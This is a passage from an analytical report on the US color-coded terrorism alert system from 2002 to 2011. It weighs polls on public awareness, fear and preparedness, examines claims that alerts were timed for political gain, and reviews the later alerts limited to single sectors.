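Early awareness of the alert level was poor. In a poll of 900 registered voters on July 9–10, 2002, only 22 percent could name it, according to Fox News' *Poll* (2002). The pollsters accepted "yellow," "elevated" or "the middle level." By February 11–12, 2003, a few days after the second national orange alert began, 84 percent answered correctly, according to *America and the War on Terrorism* (2008), a collection of polls compiled by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute.

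Differences in the questions probably explain part of this jump. In July 2002, the interviewers did not mention any change of level or read out the possible answers. According to AEI, the February 2003 interviewers told people that the level had changed the week before. The Harvard interviewers did much the same in March and also read out the five choices, so some respondents could have guessed. But the jump is too large for wording alone to explain. The scale had not moved between March and July 2002, whereas in February 2003 cable news channels kept a constant reminder of the orange alert on screen.

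People therefore seem to have learned the level when it changed and paid little attention to it otherwise. This did little harm, since they were asked to do almost nothing at yellow. In the Harvard poll, most respondents who named the wrong level thought the danger was greater than the government had announced. While the country was at orange, 16 percent thought it was at red, and only 4 percent named a level below orange.

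People could know the current color without understanding what it meant, and the American Psychological Association had warned that people would read the labels differently. The pollsters could have tested this by asking respondents how likely they thought an attack was at orange, but they did not do so in any of these three polls. They also did not test the designers' belief that people would grasp colors more easily than numbers.

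Evidence on awareness is much thinner for the years after January 2004, when the national level stayed at yellow. In September 2009, a commenter on *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, a blog post by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, wrote that his employer displayed the level at every building entrance and that he did not think anyone would notice if it changed. This is one man's impression, but it fits the July 2002 result.

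### Whether people believed the alerts

Most Americans said they took the alerts seriously, at least in 2003. In the Harvard poll, 78 percent did, with 39 percent taking them very seriously and a similar share somewhat seriously. Gallup's *Public Relieved about Terrorism as "Orange" Alert Drags On* (2003) reports that, in a poll of 1,002 adults on February 17–19, 2003, 37 percent considered the orange alert serious and applicable to them and their families. Another 33 percent thought it was serious but applied to other people, and 28 percent did not think it was serious.

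Repeated alerts did not at first lower the public's opinion of the scale. AEI lists three Fox polls on whether the color-coded system was "helpful or not." The share who called it helpful was 39 percent in November 2002, 50 percent in February 2003 and 51 percent in early June 2003. The government raised the level to orange three times between the first and last polls, and no attack followed in the United States. However, the Iraq war may have increased the share who found the system helpful, and seven months is a short period.

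The public also tolerated vague warnings better than mayors and police chiefs did. In November 2001, 66 percent told CBS News that it was a good idea for the government to issue warnings even without specific information, and 68 percent said so in August 2004. When Pew asked people to choose that same month, 66 percent wanted all the warnings the government could give, and only 28 percent thought it was putting out too many false alarms. One likely reason is that the public did not have to pay directly for the extra patrols.

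Blanton, in *Almost Half Think Alert System Stopped Terrorist Acts*, describes a Fox poll of 900 registered voters from June 30 to July 1, 2003. Forty-nine percent believed that most people ignored the alerts, and 35 percent thought the government had raised and lowered the level too often. John Gorman, the president of Opinion Dynamics, said people were "growing used to it" and that the alerts might soon be useful only to the police and other agencies. But the 49 percent were describing other people's behavior. In a Harvard survey three months earlier, nearly four in five respondents said they took the alerts seriously themselves.

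In the longest poll series in AEI's collection, the share who thought the Bush administration was overstating the terrorist threat rose from 12 percent in June 2002 to 29 percent in September 2006. This suggests that belief in the administration's account of the threat eventually weakened. However, the question did not mention the scale, and by 2006 the answers also reflected opinions about Bush and his motives.

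### Duct tape and plastic sheeting

On February 11, 2003, four days after raising the alert level to orange, the administration published its most famous advice to citizens, a set of guidelines for preparing for an attack. They recommended the usual food, water and batteries, but also duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal windows in a chemical or biological attack. Some stores reportedly sold out of tape, and some of the press coverage came close to ridicule.

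Few people followed the advice. Gallup found that 2 percent of adults had bought duct tape after the alert began, while 57 percent already had some at home and 40 percent had none. In the Harvard poll a month later, 16 percent had bought tape in the previous six months, but only 3 percent had done so because of the alerts. The share who had bought plastic sheeting because of the alerts was also 3 percent. Fourteen percent had bought at least one of the eight items on Harvard's list because of the alerts, most often food and water.

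The two polls also differed widely on a simple factual question. Gallup put ownership of duct tape at 59 percent, and Harvard put it at 75 percent five weeks later. Purchases prompted by the alerts cannot account for that gap. Small differences between pollsters on harder questions, such as whether the alerts are useful, should therefore carry little weight.

The Harvard researchers blamed confusion. Only 24 percent of respondents had heard the phrase "shelter in place" and knew what it meant, and 44 percent were not sure what officials meant by an evacuation plan. Blendon, the project's director, wanted officials to give clearer emergency instructions and say less about tape and batteries. Confusion is a plausible explanation, but of the 55 percent who had read or heard the government's advice, 80 percent called it clear. They may have understood what to buy but not how to use it.

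### What people did, and what officials had asked of them

The polls found little change in everyday behavior from the start. Roll Call's *Warning System Hasn't Caused Too Much Terror* (2003) reports that 90 percent of respondents to the February 2003 Fox poll had gone about life as usual when the alert level rose. Eleven months and three alerts later, in January 2004, 9 percent reported changing their routines. If the two polls asked similar questions, this would be evidence that the public's response was weak throughout rather than fading as people grew numb to the alerts.

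A change of routine is also a doubtful test of the public's response. HSPD-3's sample measures for each color were meant for federal agencies. For orange, GAO cited American Red Cross suggestions that the public report suspicious activity and review emergency plans, both of which a family could do without changing its day. Schneier complained in 2004 that officials were telling people to stay alert but not to alter their plans. If so, most of the 90 percent were doing as the government asked.

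Much of the other advice, such as storing three days of water, applied whatever the color. In the Harvard poll, 84 percent said they already had three days' food and water and 94 percent said they had a working flashlight, so most had little new to do when the level changed.

A Harvard survey asked more directly about precautions, and 31 percent of respondents said they took more of them during heightened alerts. That is higher than the 9 percent figure, but respondents could decide what counted as a precaution. Only 12 percent had made an evacuation plan, and 4 percent had practiced one.

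Many of those who did nothing may have judged that they were in little danger. Only 29 percent thought the community where they lived or worked might be a target. A similar share took extra precautions, although the published results do not show whether they were the same people. None of the alerts before the Harvard poll had named a place, and someone in a small town who concluded that an orange alert mainly concerned New York and Washington was probably right.

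The answers about red, the highest level, are more worrying. In the February 2003 Fox poll, 43 percent said they would change their plans if the alert went to red, but 53 percent said they would go about their business much as usual. Red could mean closed public buildings and restricted transport, so the government would have needed far more people to cooperate. But the question was hypothetical, and people might have behaved differently in a real red alert.

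Household preparation may have declined after the duct-tape alert. Carlson reports in *Fewer Americans Preparing for Terrorist Attack* that when Gallup repeated its questions about readiness a year later, fewer households were stockpiling food and water, and fewer had chosen a family contact or a safe room. But the earlier poll took place during an orange alert and within weeks of the government's advice, when preparation was probably at its height.

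### What people felt

Gallup has the best data on fear because it repeatedly asked people how worried they were that they or a family member would become a victim of terrorism. In late January 2003, 39 percent were very or somewhat worried. The figure rose to 48 percent on the weekend of the February 7 alert. By February 17–19 it had fallen to 36 percent, slightly lower than before the alert, even though the level was still orange.

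Public worry about terrorism fell quickly even before the color scale existed, from 59 percent in early October 2001 to 35 percent in late November, while the government was issuing the general warnings that led to the scale. Fear of terrorism seems to fade within weeks if no attack follows, whether or not the government publishes a level, so a rapid drop in worry under the scale is not necessarily a sign of desensitization.

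Low fear during an alert can also be a sign of confidence. On January 8, 2004, with the level at orange, Gallup's editor-in-chief, Frank Newport, told CNN (2004) that fear of being a victim was about as low as Gallup had seen it since September 11. He suggested the alert might be the reason, since people could see the government was "on the job." In a CBS News/New York Times poll of February 2003, 37 percent of respondents said the warnings made them feel mostly secure, and 40 percent said mostly anxious.

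Worry differed widely between groups. In Gallup's February 2003 poll, 47 percent of women were worried, compared with 24 percent of men. People in rural areas and suburbs were as likely to be worried as people in cities, even though the September 11 attacks had hit major cities. A national color could not correct this because it gave everyone the same warning.

### Who overestimated the danger

*Terrorism-Related Fear and Avoidance Behavior in a Multiethnic Urban Population* (Eisenman, Glik and colleagues, 2009) is the most detailed study of unequal effects. It reports a random telephone survey of Los Angeles County residents, conducted in six languages from October 2004 to January 2005, while the national level was yellow. Interviewers asked people what they thought the current color was, how much they worried about terrorism, and whether they avoided activities because of it.

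Eisenman reports that, in a sample of 2,588 households, 13 percent of Korean-Americans and 8 percent of Latinos avoided activities because of terrorism, compared with 1 percent of whites. Differences in gender, education and income did not fully explain the gaps. Members of minority groups and people with a disability or a mental illness were also more likely to believe that the alert level was red.

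These groups feared more than the government's own assessment justified, and some of them avoided ordinary activities as a result, so the concern that the public had gone numb does not apply to them. But the study does not establish that the scale caused the fear. People who already worry a great deal may guess red when asked for the color, and the study itself treated the guess as a measure of perceived risk. People who never learned the scale may also guess. A survey taken at one time cannot separate these explanations.

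### The argument that vague warnings cause fear and then apathy

The psychologist Philip Zimbardo argued in 2003 that vague alerts did harm. Cox (2010) summarizes his reasoning in *Improbable Success*, a master's thesis on terrorism warnings. Terrorists attack to spread fear, and warnings that do not specify the threat also cause fear, so vague and false alarms serve the terrorists' aim by keeping the public anxious and confused. Zimbardo wrote about the subject again in a 2006 chapter with the political scientist Rose McDermott, which Shapiro and Cohen cite when discussing why alerts might benefit a sitting president.

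Schneier explained how fear could turn into apathy. Unlike a hurricane warning, a terrorism alert gives people no task such as boarding up their windows, and has no clear end. He compared it to a prediction that a huge earthquake will strike California sometime in the next 200 years. People can't stay alert for that long, so they eventually stop caring.

The polls support only parts of this argument. Worry rose when the level went to orange in February 2003, although the approach of war with Iraq may have contributed. The increase was gone within ten days, so the national figures do not show the sustained anxiety that Zimbardo feared. His concern better fits the minority in Los Angeles who avoided activities. The low level of worry in January 2004 is consistent with the apathy Schneier described, but also with Newport's explanation that people felt protected.

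The claim that missing instructions were to blame is harder to test. The February 2003 alert included concrete instructions, and almost nobody bought the duct tape. But among people who had heard the government's advice, 38 percent said in a Harvard survey that there was nothing they could do about surviving an attack, while 56 percent thought the recommendations would improve their chances. Instructions probably help only if people believe they work, and it was hard to convince people that sealing a room with plastic would.

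### The missing evidence

No pollster seems to have asked the same questions about the color scale regularly from 2002 to 2009. Fox's three polls on whether the scale was helpful cover only seven months. Gallup's longer series measures worry about terrorism, not responses to the scale. *Who Prepares for Terrorism?* (Bourque, Mileti and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey to study what households had done to prepare since September 11, 2001, but a total over several years cannot show whether people responded less to each new alert. A government task force concluded in 2009 that the public had lost confidence in the system, but nobody had the data to trace the decline year by year.

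Australia also had a public alert scale. *Alert but less alarmed* (Stevens, Agho and colleagues, 2011) compared answers to terrorism questions from 2,081 adults in New South Wales in 2007 and 2,038 in 2010. The two surveys cannot separate the scale's effect from that of other changes between 2007 and 2010, because everyone in the state lived under the same scale.

National alerts on the American scale reached the whole country at once, which left no comparison group. The August 2004 alert covered only the financial sector in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington, so pollsters could have questioned people there and elsewhere, before and after the change. Carlson's *Terrorism Fears Not Partisan; War's Progress Is* describes Gallup's national poll from that month, which found 34 percent of Americans worried about becoming victims of terrorism, but a single national figure cannot show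 whether the alert frightened the people it was meant for.

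## The question of political timing, 2003–2009

Some critics accused the Bush administration of changing the alert level for political reasons. This could mean that officials acted for reasons other than the threat, or that they were trying to win votes. The first accusation has better evidence, which dates from twenty months before the 2004 presidential election.

### Making room for the Iraq war

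Ashcroft and Ridge ended the second national orange alert on February 27, 2003, citing the intelligence and the end of the Hajj (White House, *Joint Statement of Attorney General John Ashcroft and Secretary of Homeland Security*, 2003). Their statement did not mention Iraq, which the United States was preparing to invade.

An unnamed administration official, quoted by Shapiro and Cohen, told The New York Times that the government had also lowered the level so that it could raise it again when the war began. If the country had still been at orange, officials would have had only red left, "which involves shutting down public facilities and could create a real panic." The level returned to orange 18 days after the lowering, on March 17.

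Shapiro and Cohen call this the first publicized case of "non-threat-related gerrymandering." That is fair if the official was right, because none of HSPD-3's four questions is about leaving officials room to raise the level later. But the aim was to avoid closing public buildings, which has no obvious connection with votes. The problem came partly from the scale itself, because yellow was the lowest level in practice and officials had only one level, orange, between it and something close to a shutdown.

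Time magazine described a more ordinary dispute, in which FBI officials wanted to return to yellow because the attacks CIA analysts had thought possible around February 14 had not happened. They also worried that a long alert was exhausting local police and would damage the scale's credibility. The CIA replied that the main reasons for going to orange still held, and Ridge and Ashcroft at first sided with the CIA. Both accounts could be true, since the FBI's arguments and the wish to keep a step in reserve led to the same decision.

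### Ashcroft's warning of May 2004

Suspicion that election politics influenced terrorism warnings grew in 2004. On May 26, Ridge said that nothing required a higher threat level. Later that day, Ashcroft told reporters that al-Qaeda was "almost ready to attack the United States." The level stayed at yellow, and two days later they issued a joint statement that made the threat sound less urgent.

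Davis and Silver (2004), in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*, write that the difference in tone led some journalists to ask whether Ashcroft was stirring up fear for political ends. The doubts grew when, nearly a month later, the FBI had still not carried out the interviews it had announced as part of its response.

Ridge (2009) writes in his memoir, *The Test of Our Times*, that his staff had tried to coordinate with Ashcroft's office and received no answer. At the next Oval Office meeting, Bush told Ridge bluntly that he had undermined the attorney general. The memoir places the episode in 2003, a year too early. Ridge thought Ashcroft had overstated the danger but believed he was sincere. The episode also counts against the view that the White House used the scale to frighten voters. Ashcroft had publicly described an attack as nearly ready, which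 gave the administration an easy justification for raising the level to orange, but it did not do so.

### The financial-sector alert of August 2004

On Sunday, August 1, three days after John Kerry accepted the Democratic nomination for president, Ridge raised the level to orange for the financial sector in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington. It was the first alert limited to one industry. In the White House's *Remarks by Secretary of Homeland Security Tom Ridge Regarding Recent Threat Reports* (2004), he called the intelligence "new and unusually specific." He named the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, Prudential Financial, Citigroup and the New York Stock Exchange as targets, and said the likely weapons were car and truck bombs. He could say only that an attack might come before the election, and he had no specific information that one was imminent.

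Near the end of his statement, Ridge said that such information was "the result of the President's leadership in the war against terror."

Howard Dean, a former governor of Vermont who had lost the nomination to Kerry, raised the political question on CNN the same day. He said nobody could tell how much of the alert was genuine and how much was "politics," and that he suspected some of both. Media Matters' *Conservatives continue to misrepresent Dean's questioning of terror alert timing* (2004) quotes the rest of his answer, in which he said he had "no doubt there's a real threat here." Ten days later, Dean (2004) wrote in *Terror Alerts* that the alerts were not based solely on politics but that the timing of this one seemed to follow an election strategy. Kerry distanced himself from Dean's question in a clip that CNN broadcast on August 2, saying, "He asked a question. It's not my question."

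The strongest ground for suspicion was that Ridge had left out the age of the information. On August 4, RFE/RL's *U.S.: Terror Alert Seen As Lesson Drawn From 9/11* (2004) reported that some of it was up to four years old. Officials answered that al-Qaeda planned far ahead and was thought to have updated the material recently.

Ridge later wrote that the intelligence came from Pakistan, where authorities arrested Mohammed Naeem Noor Khan, a 25-year-old computer specialist for al-Qaeda, and then found three laptops and 51 discs in a safe house. The computers held more than 500 photographs of possible targets, with notes on how guards protected the buildings and how attackers might get past them. According to *Details Provided on Raise in Threat Level for Financial Sectors* (2004), intelligence officials told reporters on August 1 that the material covered security procedures at specific buildings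 and the types of guards at different posts. Ridge writes that the surveillance files were three years old and predated the September 11 attacks.

Ridge also writes that he knew some people would dismiss the files as old intelligence. But the transcript of his announcement does not mention their age, and the word "new" was accurate only for their discovery. He recalls identifying the source and explaining its relevance, but at the time he credited overseas operations in general terms and told reporters he would not comment on specific sources.

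Issuing the alert still seems defensible. Al-Qaeda had spent years preparing the September 11 attacks, so old surveillance could still be part of an active plan. Unlike the national alerts, this one identified specific buildings for police to guard. Shapiro and Cohen note that it was the only orange alert up to mid-2007 that was publicly associated with later arrests, in this case of a terrorist cell in London. However, they found no evidence that the alert had led to the arrests.

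The sentence about the president's leadership is harder to defend. Time's *What Tom Ridge Actually Says In His New Book* counts three sentences that the White House asked Ridge to add. Ridge says the request came minutes before he went on television, and that he disliked the wording but didn't think it was worth arguing about. Frances Townsend, Bush's homeland security adviser, recalled that she had suggested the language after Ridge previewed the speech, and that it "wasn't an order." Ridge came to think the criticism was justified and called the addition one of his few regrets. His account shows that the White House used an alert to praise a candidate for re-election, but it does not suggest that the White House had asked for the alert itself.

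Polls from that week are mixed evidence of how much the Bush campaign needed help. CNN's *Interview With Senators Kerry, Edwards; Interview With Howard Dean* (2004) opened with a poll in which Kerry had gained nothing from his convention, so the alert had no surge in his support to interrupt. But Davis and Silver cite ABC News/Washington Post polls in which Bush's lead on handling terrorism fell from 18 points on July 25 to 3 just after the convention. If the alert was meant to restore that lead, it had little immediate success. In a Fox poll of August 3–4, Bush led on the issue by 6 points, down from 15 a month earlier.

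The alert ended on November 10, eight days after Bush won re-election. It had lasted 101 days, longer than the five national alerts combined. DHS said it lowered the level because states, cities and companies had put permanent protective measures in place since August, but it did not say that the threat had passed.

The November date looks suspicious, but it also fits Ridge's statement on August 1, when the only period he could give for an attack was the run-up to the election. Officials could have explained the date by citing the end of that period, as they had with earlier alerts. If they had announced in August that the alert would lapse or be reviewed just after the election, the date would have needed no explanation.

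### How many people suspected politics

Shapiro and Cohen cite two polls from August 2004 that measured public suspicion of the alerts. In a survey that Time reported on August 6, 38 percent of likely voters suspected that the alerts might serve political ends. In a Fox News and Opinion Dynamics poll of August 3–4, 40 percent thought that increases in the alert level were wholly or partly political.

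Shapiro and Cohen describe the 40 percent as agreeing with Dean. That is roughly right, because Dean had also suspected a mixture, but the figure includes both people who thought politics had played some part and people who thought the alerts were a sham. Both polls also came within days of Dean's remarks, during the dispute over the age of the files, when suspicion was probably at a high point. Without earlier polls that asked the same questions, these two cannot show whether suspicion had grown.

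Most people still favored warnings in general that month, despite the suspicion. The effect may have been worse for mayors and police chiefs, who had to spend money based on the alert color. The scale also became a campaign issue, and Kerry promised to abolish it if he won.

### Whether warnings raised Bush's approval

Robb Willer, a doctoral student in sociology at Cornell University, published a study in September 2004 that brought data to the suspicion of political timing. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004) reports that he collected terrorism warnings from The Washington Post between February 1, 2001, and May 9, 2004, and compared them with Bush's Gallup approval ratings. A post on the blog A Technology Job Is No Excuse, *Government terrorist warnings boost President Bush's approval ratings, a Cornell sociologist finds* (2004), gives the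 totals as 26 warnings and 131 polls.

Willer used time-series regression and, according to Shapiro and Cohen, found that a major warning raised Bush's job approval by 2.75 points, after accounting for the economy and other events that usually affect a president's ratings. Approval of Bush's handling of the economy also rose. A terrorism warning contains no news about the economy, so people were probably rallying to the president in general.

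The level rose only five times in the period Willer studied, so at least 21 of the 26 warnings were statements by officials rather than changes of color. Some of those statements were made before the scale existed. Shapiro and Cohen put the average gain after the level rose at about 3 points, but that average rests on very few cases. In one of them, the level rose on March 17, 2003, the day Bush gave Saddam Hussein an ultimatum to leave Iraq.

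Willer's result is evidence that the administration stood to gain from warnings, but it does not show why officials issued them. If people rally to a president whenever they hear of a threat, an administration that issued every warning in good faith would have gained just as much. To show a political motive, a researcher would need evidence that warnings became more likely when approval fell or an election approached. The researcher would also have to rule out a real rise in threats at those times, which is difficult because terrorists choose their dates with elections in mind.

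Davis and Silver, political scientists at Michigan State University, questioned the approval effect itself. They used telephone surveys, most of them in Michigan, that happened to be under way when officials issued warnings. For six warnings, including Ashcroft's in May 2004, they could compare people interviewed up to the day of the warning with those interviewed in the next six days and those interviewed later.

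Excluding the alert at the start of the Iraq war, the share of people concerned about another attack rose by about five points after a warning and fell back within a week. Approval of Bush did not rise after these warnings. It jumped only in March 2003, when the war began, and Davis and Silver attribute that jump to Bush's decisive action.

Their surveys were probably too small to settle the matter. Each Michigan survey reached about 1,000 people over four to six weeks, so only some 150 to 200 interviews would fall in a six-day window. Even with several surveys combined, a gain of 2.75 points would be hard to tell from chance. Willer had many more polls and so was more likely to detect a small effect. The two studies are compatible if the gain was real but small and brief.

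Davis and Silver are more persuasive on how concern about terrorism related to approval of Bush. Shortly after September 11, 93 percent of people who were very concerned about terrorism approved of him, compared with 76 percent of those who were not concerned at all. In their Michigan survey of April to June 2004, the figures were 29 and 59 percent. Some people may have been worried because they already distrusted Bush, so this does not prove that fear reduced his support. But a campaign strategist could not safely assume in the summer of 2004 that frightening voters would help.

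News coverage also affected what an administration could gain from an alert. The political scientists Brigitte Nacos, Yaeli Bloch-Elkon and Robert Shapiro studied coverage of terrorist threats after September 11, including bin Laden's tapes, officials' warnings and changes in the color-coded alert level. They found that reports of a high threat increased both fear of an attack and support for Bush, consistent with Willer's findings, and that television news gave a raised level far more prominence than a lowered one. An administration could therefore get attention for an alert without timing it cleverly, and many viewers would have heard much more about its start than its end.

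### Ridge's accounts of pressure

Ridge left office early in 2005. That May, in a USA Today report quoted by Media Matters, he said he wanted to "debunk the myth" that DHS had been responsible for repeatedly raising the level. He said his department was usually the least inclined to raise it and sometimes disagreed with the intelligence assessment. He recalled that the department had sometimes answered "For that?" when other officials were "really aggressive about raising it."

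Shapiro and Cohen read Ridge's 2005 remarks as tacit confirmation that political pressure had influenced decisions. They think the only innocent explanation is that Ridge had not seen the intelligence that persuaded his colleagues. That seems too strong, since the FBI and the CIA had disagreed in February 2003 about whether the same reports justified orange, and neither had to be ignorant or partisan to do so. Ridge described officials with different standards of evidence, as one would expect with a scale that had no defined thresholds.

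Ridge's memoir, published on September 1, 2009, went further. On Friday, October 29, 2004, four days before the election, Al Jazeera broadcast a new message from Osama bin Laden. Ridge and his staff saw no reason to change the level, because bin Laden and his deputy had issued nearly twenty tapes since September 11 and this one came with no other intelligence of an attack. In a videoconference the next morning, Ashcroft strongly urged an increase and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld supported him. Ridge writes that he wondered, "Is this about security or politics?"

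FBI Director Robert Mueller sided with Ridge. Without a consensus, Townsend had no recommendation to take to the president. Ridge's public affairs chief, Susan Neely, then called Dan Bartlett, the White House communications director, who was on Air Force One and had not heard about the discussion. She told him that DHS thought the idea was terrible. By the next day the White House had dropped it, according to VPM's *The Politics of Terrorism, Part 2* (2009).

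The department's own argument was partly political. Ridge writes that it was important to remind the White House how the media had treated the August alert, and that raising the level because of a tape might be an even worse blow to the administration, "perhaps, from the election point of view, a fatal one." By late October, at least some officials thought an alert would cost Bush votes.

The officials who wanted orange also had a security argument. Terrorists had bombed trains in Madrid that March, days before a Spanish election, and Ridge agrees that everyone in the meeting had this in mind. The Los Angeles Times' *Terrorist Threat Level Unchanged*, written on the day of the debate, mentions a second tape that week, in which a masked man warned that American streets would "run red with blood." Ridge told reporters that day that such decisions were "driven by the intelligence," giving no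 hint of the doubts he later published, and he did not rule out raising the level in the next few days.

Those he named rejected the suggestion. ABC News' *Ridge backpedals on pressure to raise terror alert level* quotes Rumsfeld's spokesman calling it "nonsense," and Time reports that Ashcroft's spokespeople also denied that politics was a factor. Townsend told the Los Angeles Times that nobody had ever discussed politics in her presence when discussing the alert level (*Bush's homeland security secretary speaks out on terror alerts*).

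The publisher's press release made the charge sound firmer than the book does. It said that other cabinet members had pressured Ridge to raise the level, but Roll Call's *More Thank-All Than Tell-All* (2009) points to page 114, where he insists that the White House never directed him to do so. In interviews, he backed away from the rest of the charge. Salon's *Ridge walks back terror alert politicization claim* (2009) quotes him as saying, "I was never pressured." He told the radio program The Takeaway that he was not second-guessing anyone's motives and did not believe that politics had motivated his colleagues' arguments. He added that Secretary of State Colin Powell had also opposed an increase.

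Ridge's retreat does not quite match the memoir, where he writes that he and others in the meeting thought "something could be afoot other than simple concern about the country's safety." He had reasons to shade the story both ways, since controversy sells books and he remained a friend of Bush's. The parts his colleagues did not dispute are more useful. Two senior cabinet members wanted to raise the alert level to orange just before an election, others opposed them, and the level did not change. Ridge could only guess whether Ashcroft and Rumsfeld were thinking about votes.

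### The level on election day

The timing of the alerts does not fit well with the idea that the administration used the color scale to win elections. The national level was yellow on both federal election days of Bush's first term. The first orange alert ended on September 24, 2002, six weeks before that year's congressional elections. In 2004, the administration kept the national level at yellow after Ashcroft's warning in May and after bin Laden's tape in October. The August alert helped the administration advertise its record, but the surveillance files were real and the buildings identifiable.

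None of this rules out a political motive in a particular decision. Many people suspected one, approval probably rose slightly after warnings, and senior officials disagreed with one another, but there is no good evidence that anyone issued an alert to win votes. Ridge relied on the need for consensus as the safeguard. That requirement stopped an increase in the alert level in October 2004, but the president had appointed everyone who had to agree, so it could not reassure an outsider who distrusted all of them. A documented procedure, which GAO had found missing, would have given the administration a better answer to Dean.

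## Single-sector alerts, a fixed national level and falling trust, 2004–2011

DHS did not change the national color after January 9, 2004. Instead, it raised the level for single industries three times, and the last of those alerts was still in force when the scale ended in 2011.

### The stricter test of September 2003

The move to narrower alerts began in 2003, after complaints that the national ones were vague and expensive. Shapiro and Cohen report that Ridge announced on June 5 that DHS would try to create a procedure for local and regional alerts, which HSPD-3 had allowed from the start. In August, the Congressional Research Service (2003), which prepares background reports for members of Congress, warned in a review of the scale that people might start to doubt the threats and do nothing when the level rose.

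Within weeks, DHS adopted its stricter test, which required credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil. The blog post *High Alerts for Terror Get Harder to Impose* (con·cept, 2003) reproduces the opening of the New York Times story that reported the change on September 13. Officials used the new test to explain why they had stayed at yellow for the second anniversary of September 11, although a new videotape suggested that bin Laden and his deputy were alive and plotting. They conceded that either the anniversary or the videotape could easily have justified orange in the past. Firehouse's *U.S. Keeps Alert Level at Yellow on 9/11* quotes Ridge saying that the unchanged level reflected "a high level of risk," which is almost exactly how HSPD-3 describes orange.

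The department kept issuing vague warnings, but it began to issue some of them without changing the color. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2008 update, DHS issued a general warning on September 4, 2003, that listed aviation, critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and lightly guarded targets but gave no specific place or method. It issued another on November 21, citing a high volume of threat reports around Ramadan. A month later it again cited a rise in the volume of reports, but this time it raised the whole country to orange. Officials may have had good reasons for treating November and December differently, but their public explanations were nearly the same.

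The December alert also renewed calls for narrower alerts. In *Warning*, a Heritage Foundation commentary published the day before the alert ended, Carafano (2004) wrote that he thought the colors worked well inside the federal government, which controlled its own guards and could see the intelligence. But communities with no specific information, he wrote, either did nothing or added heavy security and overspent their overtime budgets. He wanted DHS to drop the public colors and warn particular regions and industries in plain words.

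Hawaii was one place that did little when the country went to orange in February 2003. Murphy reports in *State officials push localized color-coded alerts* that Maui had no extra police on duty and that small power plants did not take the steps on the state's own classified checklist. This inaction is understandable, since the alert had named no place.

### Banks, trains and airliners

Ridge announced the alert for financial firms in August 2004, and it became part of that election year's political dispute. At the announcement, a reporter asked whether he expected to target alerts this way more often. According to the White House transcript, he answered that national alerts raised anxiety and imposed labor costs on communities, and that DHS had always intended to be more precise when the intelligence allowed. He could describe the likely security measures, including buffer zones to keep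 unauthorized vehicles away, limits on underground parking, and photo identification for people entering the buildings. He also said there was no reason then to think that financial centers such as Chicago or Los Angeles were at higher risk, whereas no national alert had allowed a city to rule itself out as a target.

The color itself added little for New York, but the list of named buildings was new. Another reporter pointed out that the city was already at orange. Ridge agreed that the city called its permanent level orange, and he doubted that its police commissioner would go higher. The Treasury Department later judged that financial firms had handled the alert extremely well, with customers doing business as usual, and praised the industry's own center for sharing threat information.

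DHS raised the level for mass transit on July 7, 2005, hours after bombers struck London's transport system. Michael Chertoff, Ridge's successor, said the government had "no specific, credible information" of an imminent attack in the United States (Department of Homeland Security, 2005). When a reporter asked why he was raising the level anyway, Chertoff replied that al-Qaeda typically attacked in several places at once and that he was concerned about copycats. He asked transit authorities for more police, bomb-sniffing dogs and video surveillance, and asked passengers to keep riding.

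Shapiro and Cohen correctly argue that this alert broke the department's own 2003 rule. They also say that DHS lowered the level because it had no specific information, which would make both the raising and the lowering arbitrary, but this seems to be a misreading. In its August 12 statement, the Department of Homeland Security (2005) attributed the lowering to new long-term security measures on transit systems and mentioned the lack of specific intelligence only afterward.

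Chertoff's decision was also more reasonable than the rule it broke. A coordinated bombing in one Western capital is evidence about the risk in others, even when nobody has intercepted a plan. Chertoff could have counted that evidence under HSPD-3's four questions, but not under the 2003 test, at least as officials described it to the press. DHS had announced a strict standard, so it needed to either follow it or explain the exception. Chertoff instead appealed to prudence and common sense.

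The transit alert lasted 36 days, according to SecurityInfoWatch. It ended at 8 p.m. on a Friday, after the evening rush, and many large systems kept part of the extra security. The finance alert also left permanent measures, including tighter screening and stronger perimeters (Department of Homeland Security, 2004). Most of the national alerts ended because a particular date had passed, but these two ended once much of the added security had become permanent.

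The third sector alert included the only use of red. On August 10, 2006, British police arrested 21 people suspected of plotting to blow up airliners bound for the United States with liquid explosives disguised as drinks. Chertoff announced red for flights from Britain to the United States and orange for all other commercial flights, including domestic ones. He chose red partly to match Britain, which had gone to "critical," its highest level (Department of Homeland Security, 2006). There was no sign of plotting inside the United States.

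A reporter asked Chertoff how red differed from orange in practice. He explained why he had picked red for that route but did not answer the question. HSPD-3's measures for red include redirecting or constraining transport, yet he told passengers they did not need to cancel their plans. The change passengers noticed was a ban on liquids and gels in carry-on bags, which applied to red and orange flights alike. The head of the Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport checkpoints, said that such a change normally took about four weeks and that his staff had made this one in a little over four hours. They could act that quickly because the agency gives orders at checkpoints and does not have to persuade anyone.

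Shapiro and Cohen could not tell whether the color had any effect beyond those orders, and few newspaper stories mentioned it. They found 24 stories in the five major New York City papers from August 10 to 14 that contained the words "terror" and "alert," and only six of those mentioned the color scale.

The red alert for flights from Britain lasted three days. On the night of August 13, Britain went down one step, from "critical," which means that analysts expect an imminent attack, to "severe," which means that they consider one highly likely. The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Adjusts Threat Level from Red to Orange For In-Bound Flights* (2006) then announced the American reduction, which kept the liquids ban and left extra checks on flights from Britain "beyond the normal ORANGE procedures." DHS had no published definition of red and in practice used the British definition of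 "critical."

DHS never lifted the orange alert for airlines. AviationPros' *Security boosted at transit points* reports that Chertoff declined to raise the level after new plots were discovered in London in the summer of 2007, when air travel had been at orange for nearly a year. The department's status page for November 2, 2010, still listed all domestic and international flights at orange and the country at yellow. The alert had become so unremarkable that the Congressional Research Service, writing in January 2008, overlooked it and gave July 2005 as the last time DHS had raised any level to orange.

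### A level that stopped moving

The table shows the number of days at each level over about 3,332 days, from March 12, 2002, to April 26, 2011, when written notices replaced the colors. The dates of the level changes come from the Department of Homeland Security's chronology.

| Who was on alert | Level | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | Yellow | 3,239 |
| Whole country | Orange | 93 |
| Financial firms in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington | Orange | 101 |
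| Mass transit | Orange | 36 |
| Flights from Britain | Red | 3 |
| Commercial aviation | Orange | about 1,720 |

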